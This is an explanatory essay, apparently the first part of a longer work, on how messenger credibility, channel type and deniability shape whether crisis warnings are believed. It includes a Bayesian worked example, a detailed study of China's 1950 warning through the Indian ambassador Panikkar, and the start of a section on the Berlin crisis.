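# How channel status and source credibility affect whether international warnings are heeded in crises

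## What has to happen for a warning to be heeded

In crises, governments have used ambassadors, neutral envoys, spies and public speeches to warn a rival that they will attack unless it stops. Governments have believed some warnings and dismissed others with much the same content. Political scientists study whether the messenger matters as part of the theory of signalling, which deals with how states convey their intentions and how other states judge whether to believe them. Some put great weight on the messenger. A competing explanation is that the receiver's interests, its earlier beliefs and the decisions it has already made settle the outcome, whoever brings the message.

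A *warning* is a message that harm will follow. It is a threat if the sender says it will cause the harm itself if the receiver acts in a certain way. If the harm will come from someone or something else, the warning is an alert, as when one state tells another that terrorists are planning to strike its capital. A *red line* is a limit that the sender says it will not accept anyone crossing.

### Four steps

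A warning can fail at four points. Someone has to send it, it has to arrive with its meaning intact, and the receiver has to believe it and then act on it.

Failures to send a warning are easy to overlook because they leave no message in the archives. *Deterrence and Perception* (Jervis 1982/83) argues that leaders generally think their own intentions are plain, especially when they have no wish to expand, and so rarely ask how they look to the other side. Japan's leaders had no doubt in 1941 that the United States would fight if they attacked Pearl Harbor, but many expected a limited war followed by a settlement that left Japan in control of East Asia. Hitler expected Britain and France to fight in 1939 but doubted that they would go on once he had defeated Poland. A warning that these countries would keep fighting after early defeats might have mattered, but their leaders made little effort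 to send one because they thought it obvious. Jervis grants that it would have been very hard to convey, since it concerned how they would behave years later.

Recipients can also interpret a message differently than the sender intended. In 1907 and 1908, President Theodore Roosevelt portrayed the American quarrel with Japan as tense to get Britain to restrain Tokyo. British officials concluded that Washington was the one that needed a warning. Jervis writes that Roosevelt's effort left Britain less willing to cooperate against Japan than before.

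In the Falklands crisis of 1982, Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, was told plainly and correctly that Britain would fight, but he didn't believe it. Argentina had seized the islands from Britain, and the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, was trying to mediate. Andrew Kydd (2002) recounts in *Which Side Are You On?* that Haig sent an envoy to see Galtieri alone and tell him in Spanish that without a settlement the British would fight and the United States would support them. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight."

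Recipients may believe a warning and still not do what the sender wants. Roosevelt declared that he would have to send troops to Cuba if the factions fighting there raided American property. Both factions thought an American intervention would help them, so they began harassing Americans. Jervis gives a case from the 1960s, when officials in Washington worked hard to make their threats against North Vietnam credible but missed the fact that the North was willing to fight the war they were threatening. A more trusted messenger would not have made either policy succeed, and in Cuba would have made things worse. An ignored warning is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the messenger lacked standing. Standing mainly affects whether the warning is believed and, to a lesser degree, whether it is understood as intended.

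### Channels and messengers

A *channel* is the route by which a message travels. The main types differ in who speaks and in *deniability*, the sender's ability to disown the message later with few consequences.

| Channel | Who carries the message | How easily the sender can disown it |
|---|---|---|
| Official channel, such as an embassy | An authorised person who speaks in the government's name | With difficulty, because the words bind the government |
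| Public speech | A leader or spokesman, before foreign and domestic audiences | With the most difficulty, because everyone heard it |
| Crisis line, or hotline | Leaders or officers, by text or voice, over a standing link between two governments | With difficulty, though the exchange can stay secret |
| Back channel | A confidential envoy outside the normal diplomatic service, with the leaders' knowledge | Fairly easily, while the contact stays secret |
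| Intermediary | A third person or state | Fairly easily, since the sender can say that the carrier misunderstood |
| Track 2 meeting | Experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments | Very easily |
| Spy | An agent who reports what a government has said or planned in private | The government may never have meant to send a message at all |

Diplomats call a Track 2 meeting "Track 1.5" when serving officials also attend. The boundaries are loose in practice. An ambassador can deliver a formal note in the morning and a personal hint at dinner, and the receiver has to work out which one binds the government.

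A deniable message lets a government test a position that it cannot yet take in public, and it can let the other side give way without a visible defeat. A message can be deniable because of its wording as well as its channel. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, in its entry on signaling, notes that ambiguous language allows several readings and plausible denial. But a sender who can disown a message risks less by sending a false one, so a careful receiver will give it less weight. China ran into this difficulty in 1950, when it warned the United States through the Indian ambassador in Beijing.

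### Why rivals discount each other's words

A state that is willing to fight and a state that is bluffing both gain if the other side backs down, so both have the same reason to say they will fight. A statement of resolve alone therefore does little to help the other side tell them apart. Economists call such a statement *cheap talk*, meaning a message that the sender loses nothing by sending, whether it is true or false.

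Cheap talk often works well as communication. In Kydd's example, two people arranging where to meet have no reason to mislead each other. A stranger who asks the time will also normally get a true answer, because the person with the watch does not care what the stranger does with it. Cheap talk is harder to trust when interests conflict, as they do in a crisis. By this reasoning, an alert should be easier to believe than a threat, because its sender often gains nothing by inventing it. But a receiver who sees the sender as an enemy may still suspect a motive.

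Jervis separated signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo set out his definitions in the 2022 memorial roundtable that opens with Francis Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, means what the parties have openly or tacitly agreed it means. An index carries some inherent evidence because observers believe it is inseparable from the state's capabilities or intentions. Jack Snyder writes in *Robert Jervis* (2000) that scholars now commonly call the two cheap talk and costly signals. These terms match Jervis's only roughly, because an index need not be a message. For example, an observer who thinks that governments start wars to distract their publics may treat riots in a rival's cities as an index, although nobody staged the riots to influence him.

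A *costly signal* is a statement or act that a bluffer would find too costly to imitate. The standard example is mobilising an army, which raises the risk of war, so a state that doesn't intend to fight would rather avoid it. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, sorts these signals by when the sender bears the cost, with examples from AI policy. A government can tie its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs at the start, for instance by building large facilities to test AI systems. It can take on installment costs, which fall due later, such as continuing verification. Or it can pay up front for something whose cost it may partly recover, such as AI models whose workings are easier to interpret. Public threats are a way of tying hands, because a leader who makes one and then retreats may suffer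 politically at home, which scholars call audience costs. A private message through an envoy carries none of these costs automatically, so the theory in its simplest form gives it little weight.

That simple form is too strict. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Robert Trager (2010) modelled negotiations in which a threat endangers the whole relationship between two states as well as the issue under negotiation. If the target may respond with a general breach in relations, a state that cares little about the issue has reason to keep quiet. The target can therefore learn something from a threat even when making it requires no sacrifice. Trager concedes in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* that between states that are already deeply hostile, such threats sometimes cannot change the other side's view at all. This is presumably because these states have little relationship left to lose.

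Trager's *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* argues that an adversary can learn something from a great power's promise to fight for a smaller state, because the promise emboldens the smaller state and so raises the chance that the great power will have to fight. This requires the two partners' interests to be close enough, and the protector to be powerful but not too powerful.

### What the receiver asks about the messenger

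*Source credibility* is how far an audience believes that a source is informed and honest. It depends on whether the audience thinks the source knows the subject and shares the audience's interests. Social psychologists have studied credibility for decades, mostly with ordinary citizens, and Nicolas Dragojlovic (2008) brought their work to international relations in *Beyond Framing*. In this literature, a *source cue effect* is a change in a message's persuasiveness caused by the identity of its source rather than by its content.

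Dragojlovic drew on a survey experiment with 1,834 Americans, fielded in late 2005 and early 2006, about support for the International Criminal Court. Some respondents first heard that Republican leaders had expressed more support for the court than Democratic leaders had. This cue raised support by 12 percentage points among Republicans and lowered it by 8 among Democrats, while total support stayed at about 73% with or without it. A distrusted source can thus push its audience the other way. However, the respondents were citizens answering a question that put them in no danger, and the research suggests that people rely on such cues most when they know little about the matter. A cabinet with intelligence files should need them less, although such files seldom settle whether a rival is willing to fight.

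A government in a crisis judges a warning by whether the person delivering it is informed and honest, and whether the sender can disown it.

An intermediary who only repeats what a state has told him cannot show whether it is bluffing. Kydd points out that a state with a motive to bluff its opponent has the same motive to bluff the mediator, who would then pass the bluff along in good faith. The intermediary may confirm that the state really did send the message, which helps it arrive intact. To add evidence about the state's resolve, he needs information of his own, for example from intelligence or from long acquaintance with the people who will decide.

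Kydd's result on honesty is that a neutral mediator is not the most believable, contrary to what most people would expect. In his model, one side holds something it wants to keep without a fight, as Argentina held the Falklands after the invasion. It must decide how much to concede without knowing whether its opponent is willing to fight. The mediator has an imperfect hint about the opponent's willingness. In Kydd's numerical illustration, the side deciding what to concede starts out thinking the opponent is equally likely to fight or not, and the hint is right 60% of the time. An honest report would therefore move its estimate of the chance that the opponent will fight to 60% or 40%.

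A mediator who cares only about peace always has reason to warn that the opponent will fight, whether or not it is true, because the warning leads the receiver to lower its demands and makes war less likely. The receiver can work this out, so it learns nothing from the warning. A mediator who favours the opponent has an even stronger incentive to give the same warning. The warning is believable only from a mediator who leans somewhat towards the receiver, because she wants the receiver to get more and would have said so if she thought the opponent was weak. Kydd also finds that a mediator is not credible if she is so partisan that she wants larger demands than the receiver itself would make with the same information.

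"Leaning towards" here means wanting a settlement closer to the receiver's wishes, not feeling personal warmth. The reasoning fits an idea Dragojlovic reports from the psychology of persuasion, that a source gains credibility by taking a position against its own interest.

Kydd compares two envoys. Haig admitted that his sympathy lay with Britain, and Galtieri did not believe him. In June 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin, whose government sympathized with Serbia, persuaded the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic to accept terms over Kosovo only slightly better than those Serbia had already rejected. Russian officials told Milosevic to take the prospect of a NATO ground attack seriously. The contrast suggests that an envoy's sympathies matter, but the military pressure also differed. NATO had been bombing Serbia for weeks and was moving troops to Albania, so Milosevic had much more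 than Russian advice to go on. Britain had sent a fleet, but it had not yet retaken anything. The model explains why Galtieri could reasonably discount Haig's warning, but it cannot show that he would have believed a friendlier envoy.

A believable mediator can make war more likely. If the receiver was already frightened enough to concede a great deal, an honest report that the opponent is probably weak leads it to demand more.

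A warning is easier to believe when the sender has a reputation for honesty. Anne Sartori (2003), in *The Might of the Pen*, treated diplomacy as cheap talk in a repeated game, with different issues at stake each time. In this game, a state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate in the near future and is less likely to get what it wants. A government therefore has reason to forgo some bluffs over small matters so that others will believe it over large ones. This gives even a private message some weight, provided that others can hold the government to it. A hint from an unofficial envoy is easier to disown, so it puts less of the government's reputation at risk.

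It is much less certain how such reputations work in practice. Jervis thought that a threat's credibility depends partly on who makes it and not only on the situation, but he also wrote that scholars knew remarkably little about how these judgements form. It is unclear whether a reputation belongs to the leader, the regime or the country, and how fast it fades. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) offers a partial answer from statistics on international disputes. A state's past actions were closely connected to whether it faced new disputes later, even in circumstances unlike those of the original dispute. Because this evidence concerns conduct in disputes, it supports Sartori's claim about truthfulness only indirectly. A state's reputation may depend on its competence as well as its honesty, since a false claim made in good faith also damages trust. The governments that heard American warnings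 about Ukraine in 2021 and 2022 remembered what Washington had said about Iraq.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much the source can matter. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a threat is real, and will change course only if it comes to believe the chance is at least 40%. If the threat is real, a warning will arrive 90% of the time.

The first case is a distrusted source, which passes on a warning 90% of the time when the threat is real and 60% of the time when it is not. In 1,000 such situations, the 200 real threats produce 180 true warnings, and the other 800 situations produce 480 false ones. Of the 660 warnings, 27% are true. A warning therefore raises the government's belief that the threat is real from 20% to 27%, and the government carries on as before.

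A trusted source would pass on a false warning only 10% of the time. The 800 harmless situations now yield 80 warnings, so 180 out of 260 are true, or 69%. The government changes course. The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

belief after the warning = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × false-warning rate)

The two sources differ only in their false-warning rate. Dishonesty raises it, and so does deniability, because a sender who can deny a warning suffers little if it proves false. Poor information can raise it too, so an honest but excitable envoy may have the same false-warning rate as a liar. Poor information would also lower the 90%, since an ill-informed source misses real threats. Kydd's peace-loving mediator is a limiting case. She gives the same warning whether or not the opponent will fight,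 so belief stays at 20%.

The 40% threshold reflects the receiving government's interests. If changing course would fully avert the harm, it is worth doing once the probability of the threat, multiplied by the harm, exceeds the loss from giving way. At a 40% threshold, that loss is two-fifths as large as the harm. If it were three-quarters as large, the government would ignore the trusted source too, even though it believes the warning is more likely true than false.

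Prior belief matters just as much. With these numbers, a government whose prior was below about 7% would ignore both sources, and one whose prior was above about 31% would heed either. The source decides the outcome only when the prior lies between these values. Similarly, in Kydd's model, a receiver that is confident enough that its opponent is weak, or that its opponent is strong, will not change its offer whatever the mediator reports.

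Real leaders do not revise their beliefs this neatly. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Keren Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how British officials judged Nazi Germany and how two American administrations judged the Soviet Union. Leaders relied on their own theories and expectations, sometimes passed over costly signals, and gave more attention to vivid information such as impressions from personal meetings. Intelligence agencies looked mainly at weapons. In the arithmetic above, every informative warning moves belief at least a little, but some leaders may not revise their views at all, even on good evidence. Yarhi-Milo studied judgments of long-term intentions, not responses to crisis warnings, but it isn't obvious that leaders would weigh evidence better in a crisis, when they have less time to reflect. They might therefore give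 a meeting with a trusted envoy more weight than its content deserves, and a formal note less.

The example also assumes that the government still has a choice. If it has already ordered its army forward, or staked its political survival on an offensive, stopping may be so damaging that no messenger could be credible enough to persuade it. Such a government also has a motive to find fault with the messenger. An official who wrote that an envoy was unreliable may have been recording the reason for a decision or making an excuse for it. The historian's best evidence is often whether the doubts about the envoy came before or after the decision to go ahead.

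## Korea, 1950: China's warning through the Indian ambassador

American, Chinese and Soviet records of the Korean War crisis are all partly in print, so historians can often tell whether doubts about the messenger came before or after the decision to go ahead. North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950 across the 38th parallel, the line of latitude that divided the peninsula. A United Nations force under the American general Douglas MacArthur at first held only a pocket around the port of Pusan. On 15 September it landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean front, and the North Korean army collapsed within days. Washington then had to choose between stopping at the parallel and going on to unify Korea, which would bring UN troops to the Yalu River, the border with China.

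The People's Republic of China, founded in October 1949, warned through K. M. Panikkar, the Indian ambassador in Beijing, that it would act if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. They crossed on 7 October 1950, and Chinese troops were fighting them before the end of the month. American officials distrusted Panikkar because they took him for a communist sympathiser. It is much less clear that their distrust led them to disregard his accurate warning, as the familiar account claims.

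### The warnings of September

The United States did not recognise China's communist government and had no embassy in Beijing. The State Department still had consuls in Beijing and Shanghai in January 1950, but it closed its posts on the mainland that year. Bruce Riedel notes in *Catastrophe on the Yalu* (2017) that India was one of the few non-communist states with an ambassador in Beijing, so it carried messages in both directions. On 18 September the American ambassador in Delhi, Loy Henderson, passed a message from Washington to Bajpai, the senior official of the Indian foreign ministry. Bajpai promised to have Panikkar, India's ambassador in Beijing, tell the Chinese that it was in their own interest to stay out of Korea. Henderson reported in *The Ambassador in India (Henderson) to the Secretary of State* (1950) that Bajpai agreed the message would work better as India's own opinion,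 so Beijing would not be told that it came from Washington.

Chinese warnings were already reaching American officials. Ovodenko (2007), in *(Mis)interpreting Threats*, used mostly the officials' own papers to trace what they learned from 1 September to mid-October. On 5 September James Wilkinson, the consul general in Hong Kong, reported a threat by Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, to fight UN forces outside Chinese territory if they approached the Yalu. A week later O. Edmund Clubb, who ran the State Department's Office of Chinese Affairs and had been consul general in Beijing at the start of the year, passed on a reliable informant's report that China's leaders had decided they could not stay neutral. The same day, Wilkinson argued that China had "planted" any troops in Manchuria, the region north of the Yalu, to make Americans think it would intervene.

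After Inchon, the warnings grew more pointed. Panikkar reported on 20 September that crossing the parallel might bring in China or the Soviet Union. Five days later, General Nie Rongzhen, China's acting chief of staff, told him that China would not "sit back with folded hands" while the Americans came up to the border, as Chen (1994) recounts in *China's Road to the Korean War*. On 27 September Washington learned that Nie had promised resistance to American provocations.

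That same day President Harry Truman authorised MacArthur to cross the parallel and destroy the North Korean army, but only if neither China nor the Soviet Union had intervened and Washington did not expect them to. MacArthur was also to send only South Korean troops into the provinces nearest the border. American units then waited south of the parallel for the UN General Assembly to approve the advance. For ten days, therefore, a warning could still have changed the plan, and under the terms of the authorisation it should have if Washington had believed it.

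By 29 September Alan Kirk, the US ambassador in Moscow, had received much the same warning from two sources. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State* (Kirk, 1950) reports that British diplomats had learned from the Indians that a Chinese decision to fight if UN forces crossed the 38th parallel had been taking shape since mid-September. A Dutch diplomat told his embassy that the Dutch chargé in Beijing had come to a similar conclusion. Kirk found it hard to accept either report. He reasoned that China's best time to intervene had been the summer, when UN troops were desperately defending the area around Pusan and a mass of Chinese infantry would have defeated them. He thought Beijing was probably bluffing, though he advised prudence.

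Zhou publicly warned on 30 September that the Chinese people would not "supinely tolerate" a savage invasion of their neighbours. The first South Korean troops crossed the parallel that day or the next. Hong Kong's China Mail reported both events under one headline, *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950).

### What Zhou said and what Washington received

Around midnight on 2 October, a Chinese official had Panikkar woken and asked him to come to Zhou's house. Panikkar cabled Delhi at 1:30 a.m. *Panikkar's 1950 Ordeal*, the Indian History Collective's excerpt from Narayani Basu's biography of the ambassador, describes the summons.

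A Chinese record of the conversation appeared in a 1990 selection of Zhou's diplomatic papers and is available as the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950). Zhou thanked the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, for a letter and said that most of its questions would need study, but Korea was urgent. He said American troops were trying to cross the parallel and widen the war, and if they really did, China could not sit by: *women yao guan*. He asked Panikkar to report this to Nehru.

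The verb *guan* means to concern oneself with something or to take it in hand. Chen translates the phrase as "We will be forced to intervene", while the Wilson Center's summary says that China "will take charge of the issue". Zhou did not mention troops, and Panikkar did not ask what *guan* would involve, but he did ask what Zhou meant by wanting to keep the conflict local. Zhou answered that the fighting must stop at once, foreign troops must leave, and the countries concerned must meet at the United Nations to settle the matter. When Panikkar pointed out that the Americans might cross within twelve hours and that Delhi would need about eighteen to do anything useful, Zhou replied that this was the Americans' affair.

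Two days later, Webb sent the warning to twelve American posts in Europe and Asia and asked them for any information that might clarify Chinese or Soviet intentions (Webb, 1950, *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*). His version of the warning differs from the Chinese record in several ways.

| | Zhou, in the Chinese record | Webb's telegram of 5 October |
|---|---|---|
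| Condition | American troops cross the 38th parallel | American troops cross the 38th parallel |
| What China will do | "We will *guan*" | Send troops across the frontier to help defend North Korea |
| South Korean troops | No explicit rule | China will not act if only they cross |
| Terms for peace | A ceasefire, withdrawal of foreign troops, talks at the UN | None |

As the warning was passed on, the threat became sharper and the offer of talks dropped out. The exemption for South Koreans is a reasonable inference from what Zhou said. He threatened only American troops, and when he mentioned a report that some of the American general Walker's men had already crossed the 38th parallel, he noted that it was unclear whether they were American or South Korean. The extra precision may have come from the interpreter, Panikkar's cable or officials in Delhi. The 1990 editors may also have tidied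 Zhou's words. Panikkar remembered Zhou saying that China would be "forced to intervene in Korea".

Riedel writes that Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee dismissed the warning as not specific enough. That criticism would be fair of Zhou's words in the Chinese record, but not of the version Webb sent out, which specified the trigger, the response and the exception. The Americans who called the threat a bluff had this more specific version.

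### How American officials reacted

The warning reached Washington quickly. According to Thompson's *China Threatens Intervention in Korean War (3 OCT 1950)*, the State Department forwarded it to the Army on 3 October. Officials immediately disagreed about it. Kirk called it a ploy, and Wilkinson thought Beijing wanted to pose as the champion of Asian nationalism. Secretary of State Dean Acheson judged it a bluff pending more information. He saw some risk in going on but a greater risk in "showing hesitation and timidity".

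Others were alarmed. The Office of Chinese Affairs wrote that the threat "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff", and Clubb suggested considering an Indian plan to reconcile the American and Soviet resolutions at the UN. U. Alexis Johnson, of the office for Northeast Asia, thought Zhou was probably bluffing but did not want to take the risk, so he proposed sending only South Korean troops north.

Ovodenko uses these papers to dispute an older account in which Truman's advisers, having agreed on a policy, collectively ignored warnings. He finds that both those who doubted war would come and the few who expected it grew more worried through September and October. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had focused mainly on a possible Soviet attack over the summer, but on 9 October they sent MacArthur what was perhaps their first message solely about a Chinese attack. On the same day Philip Jessup, the ambassador-at-large,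 wrote that it was reasonable to assume that Beijing feared an invasion of Manchuria. Even Dean Rusk, an Assistant Secretary of State who favoured the advance, conceded on 14 October that a Chinese declaration of war was "not impossible (though improbable)".

The documents show two reasons why none of this stopped the advance. One is that some officials thought giving way would bring on the attack. On 6 October Henderson gave Bajpai a memorandum for Nehru, and in his report of the conversation he explained that hesitating before Chinese threats might encourage Beijing to intervene. An official who reasons this way will treat a more convincing threat as a stronger reason to press on.

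The other reason was that few people feared the Chinese army. The Joint Chiefs had considered that the warning might be true and decided to continue anyway, telling MacArthur on 9 October to keep fighting even if the Chinese came in, as long as he had a reasonable chance of success. China had almost no air force, its troops had just come out of a long civil war, and its cities lay open to American bombers. By the reasoning in the previous section, a government ignores even a warning it believes if the harm looks small compared with the loss from giving way.

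Johnson's proposal shows how serious the officials considered that loss. Washington understood Zhou to mean that China would stay out if only South Korean troops went north. The United States could therefore have heeded the warning and still kept South Korean troops advancing into North Korea. The government did not adopt the proposal. On 7 October the General Assembly passed a resolution in favour of unifying Korea, and the American First Cavalry Division crossed the parallel.

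China's foreign ministry responded with another public warning, saying that the Chinese people could not "stand idly by". Wilkinson (1950), in *The Consul General at Hong Kong (Wilkinson) to the Secretary of State*, reported that the warning had caused a flurry in Hong Kong's gold market but had not changed the general opinion there that China would keep out. The CIA wrote on 12 October that intervention had become more likely, but that it still saw "no convincing indications" that China intended to intervene on a full scale.

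Truman called a meeting with MacArthur on Wake Island partly to ask him about the danger. Bradley (1950), in *Substance of Statements Made at Wake Island Conference on 15 October 1950*, compiled the record from the participants' notes. After a long discussion of railways, elections and currency, Truman asked about the chances of Chinese or Soviet interference, and MacArthur answered, "Very little." He said that at most 60,000 Chinese could get across the Yalu, and that if they tried to reach Pyongyang there would be "the greatest slaughter". He also discounted the Soviet threat, and the next speaker then asked what to do about war criminals.

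Within four days Chinese divisions were crossing the Yalu, in a force that Riedel puts at 260,000 and Ovodenko at over 300,000.

### Why Washington distrusted Panikkar

Truman wrote in his memoirs, which Basu quotes, that Panikkar had regularly "played the game of the Chinese Communists" and was not an impartial observer, so the warning might be only communist propaganda. Acheson called it the "mere vaporings of a panicky Panikkar". Walter McConaughy, the former consul general in Shanghai, called him a man without integrity whose dislike of the West inclined him towards China. MacArthur and his intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, rejected the message as propaganda from an untrustworthy source.

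Some of this distrust was prejudice against neutral India. When India was about to recognise the Beijing government in December 1949, Bajpai felt he had to assure the Americans that it was not trying to "flirt" with communists (Henderson, 1949). Panikkar had also written books on the struggle against Western imperialism.

But Panikkar had earned some of the distrust himself. His deputy, T. N. Kaul, remembered that Western diplomats flocked to him for news after each meeting with Zhou, and that he took mischievous delight in misleading them. When Kaul objected, Panikkar laughed and called them a "bunch of fools". Panikkar was very well informed, but any Western diplomat who realized he was misleading them had reason to doubt his honesty. There was less reason to doubt his cable of 3 October, because it was a report to his own government, which he had no evident wish to deceive.

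Panikkar could also be wrong when he relied on Zhou. After dining with Zhou in early September, he told Delhi that China planned no immediate military action against Tibet. Chinese troops marched in on 7 October. This mistake came to light too late to explain the American reaction four days earlier, but it shows that a faithful report of Zhou's words was not always a reliable guide to what China would do.

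The order of events suggests that officials first doubted that China would intervene and then found in Panikkar good reasons to dismiss the warning. Acheson told the National Security Council on 7 September that he doubted China would intervene openly, and the ambassador in Seoul said a day later that it would stay out. In mid-September Washington was still willing to have Panikkar carry its own message. Ovodenko's dated example of an attack on Indian reliability is a CIA memorandum of 2 October, written after Truman's authorisation but before anyone in Washington knew of the midnight meeting. Officials may have distrusted Panikkar earlier without writing it down, and suspicion of India went back at least to 1949.

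### Other reasons for disbelief

Most American officials thought that Moscow directed Beijing's foreign policy. If Stalin made the decisions, Zhou's warning had little credibility, whoever delivered it. Officials therefore watched the Soviet Union for signs of what China would do. When American aircraft attacked a Soviet airfield, the Soviet government protested only mildly, and officials concluded that the Soviets wanted no wider war and that the Chinese would stay out too. The CIA suggested that Moscow was using Chinese threats to intimidate the West. In fact, as Riedel points out, Stalin was encouraging China to fight while promising very little help.

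Washington discounted Chinese threats partly because Acheson expected the Chinese to weigh costs as he did. He thought it would be "sheer madness" for them to take on the United States with so many troubles at home. He and his colleagues also believed that public assurances had made their peaceful intentions plain, but Beijing discounted those assurances. They gave too little weight to how American actions looked from Beijing. The Seventh Fleet had stood between the mainland and Taiwan since June, and American aircraft had bombed places in Manchuria, apparently by accident.

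MacArthur's intelligence staff also dismissed sources whose bias was the opposite of Panikkar's. In early October an anti-communist source in China reported that the communists would fight if American troops crossed the parallel, because a UN occupation of North Korea would threaten Mao Zedong's regime. The report was accurate, but the officers judged it unreliable. They rejected other reports from Chinese Nationalists as politically motivated. The Nationalists did have a motive, since a war between Washington and Beijing was their best hope of returning to the mainland. But if the main problem had been distrust of people sympathetic to Beijing, the officers should have given more weight to the same prediction when it came from Beijing's opponents.

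Beijing made its warning harder to believe by hiding its military preparations. Reports reached MacArthur that the Chinese were clearing civilians from the Manchurian side of the Yalu to conceal military activity, and that soldiers were crossing at night in civilian clothes. Secrecy made sense for an army that hoped to surprise its enemy, but it concealed preparations that could have backed China's verbal threat with a costly signal.

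Commitment to the decision is the hardest of these causes to weigh. The historians whom Ovodenko criticises argue that officials grew less receptive to warnings as they committed themselves to unifying Korea. He replies that officials' concern rose over the same weeks. His evidence is good, but it refutes only the claim that commitment kept them from seeing the danger. They could have seen it and still been unwilling to accept the consequences of avoiding it. Senator Joseph McCarthy was accusing the State Department of giving communism a free hand in Asia, and most of the press wanted the army to keep advancing. Stopping would also have left in place a North Korean government that might attack again. These reasons to continue would have been just as strong if the warning had come from someone Acheson admired.

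### Whether a better messenger would have changed the outcome

More trusted people gave Washington similar warnings. The Dutch chargé in Beijing represented an ally, and Clubb was the State Department's own China specialist. In London, the chiefs of staff under Field Marshal William Slim, who knew China well, had worried since July about an advance beyond the parallel. None of them changed American policy. By Kydd's reasoning about mediators, the British, like the Indians, had little credibility because they wanted the Americans to stop, in Britain's case out of fear for Hong Kong.

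These warnings are not a clean test, because some were not independent of Panikkar. The Dutch foreign ministry had asked its chargé for a report after learning what Panikkar was saying, and the memoranda of 3 October were responses to his cable. They show that respected people could take the warning seriously without persuading their superiors, but not what would have happened if Zhou had spoken to an American diplomat in person.

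Better evidence comes from the end of October, when Chinese troops routed an American force at Unsan, in North Korea, and then withdrew. A defeat in battle is much harder to dismiss than an ambassador's warning. Yet Willoughby called it unimportant, and on 6 November American intelligence estimated that only 30,000 Chinese troops were in Korea. MacArthur kept advancing towards the Yalu until the last week of November, when China launched a massive offensive that drove the UN armies back to the 38th parallel by the end of the year. If Unsan did not persuade MacArthur, a more respectable envoy probably would not have done so in early October.

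An American embassy in Beijing might also have helped because its staff could have asked questions. Washington received the threat through Panikkar and had no quick way to find out what *guan* meant, or whether Beijing would accept a halt short of the Yalu. The British Foreign Office thought in late September that China would probably seek a buffer zone.

Whether any of this could have prevented the war depends on what Mao intended. Chen argues that Mao had essentially decided before Zhou spoke to Panikkar. On the afternoon of 2 October, Mao told the inner leadership that the question was "not whether or not but how fast" to send troops. Chen reproduces a telegram from that day in which Mao tells Stalin that twelve divisions will start moving on 15 October. Zhou summoned Panikkar some hours later. Chen therefore suggests that the warning may have been meant to delay the Americans while China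 finished its preparations, or to justify the war at home and abroad. He doesn't rule out that it was a last attempt to avoid war.

The message that reached Stalin was very different. *Ciphered Telegram from Roshchin in Beijing to Filippov* (Roshchin, 1950) contains Mao's reply to Stalin, whose cover name was Filippov. Mao said that sending a few divisions might provoke an open war with the United States, that it was better to "show patience now", and that the leadership had taken no final decision. Roshchin, the Soviet ambassador, was puzzled by the change and guessed that Nehru's appeals for restraint might have contributed to it. Mao may have drafted the first text and sent the second. Either way, Chen's evidence for a settled decision is weaker than it looked, and Zhou may have meant his warning more sincerely than Chen supposes.

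China's leaders debated intervention for days. When the Politburo met on 4 October, most of those present had reservations, citing the economy, unfinished land reform, the unconquered islands and American firepower. General Peng Dehuai helped turn the meeting in Mao's favour the next day. Mao issued the formal order on 8 October, the day after the Americans crossed the 38th parallel. In *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai* (1950), he confirmed it on 13 October even though the Soviets would not provide air cover. Chen thinks the Politburo debate was largely a way for Mao to bring his colleagues round to a choice he had already made. But even in the telegram that Chen prints, Chinese troops were at first to fight only enemies who attacked north of the parallel, and to wait for Soviet weapons before going on the offensive.

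An American halt on 3 October would therefore probably have delayed a clash and given the doubters in Beijing a better argument. Johnson's version, in which the South Koreans would go on alone, was less safe than it looked in Washington. By 13 October, with the Americans across the parallel, Mao was planning to attack the South Korean units first, which he was confident of beating. He might have attacked them even if they had kept advancing towards the Yalu without the Americans.

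## Berlin, 1958–1963: private messages, public threats and actions compared

In Korea, Washington had to judge a handful of warnings, the most important of which came through an ambassador it disliked. In the Berlin crisis, which began eight years later, Soviet and East German officials repeatedly threatened the Western powers for five years in speeches, broadcasts and confidential talks. Because the American records are now almost completely open, researchers can study how much each kind of warning influenced the White House on average, as well as what happened to particular messages.

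After the Second World War the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each occupied a sector of Berlin, which lay more than 100 miles inside what became East Germany. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the three Western powers six months to withdraw from West Berlin. He threatened otherwise to hand control of the access routes to East Germany, which might close them. The Western powers refused to leave, and by May 1959 he had dropped the ultimatum. He issued another in June 1961, when he met the American president, John F. Kennedy, in Vienna. In August East Germany closed the border inside the city and began to build the Wall, which stopped its citizens from leaving through West Berlin. In late October Soviet and American tanks faced each other about 100 yards apart at Checkpoint Charlie, one of the crossing points, before both sides pulled back. Talks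 continued into 1962, and the tension eased after the Soviet retreat over Cuba that autumn.

Khrushchev's threats worried American officials enough that they planned for nuclear war, but the Western powers did not meet his demands and kept their troops in Berlin throughout. Research on this case is therefore mainly about whether Washington believed him.

### Audience costs

The usual argument for public threats comes from Fearon's (1994) *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. In his model, two leaders confront each other in public, and each chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers a domestic political penalty, called an audience cost, which grows as the confrontation goes on.

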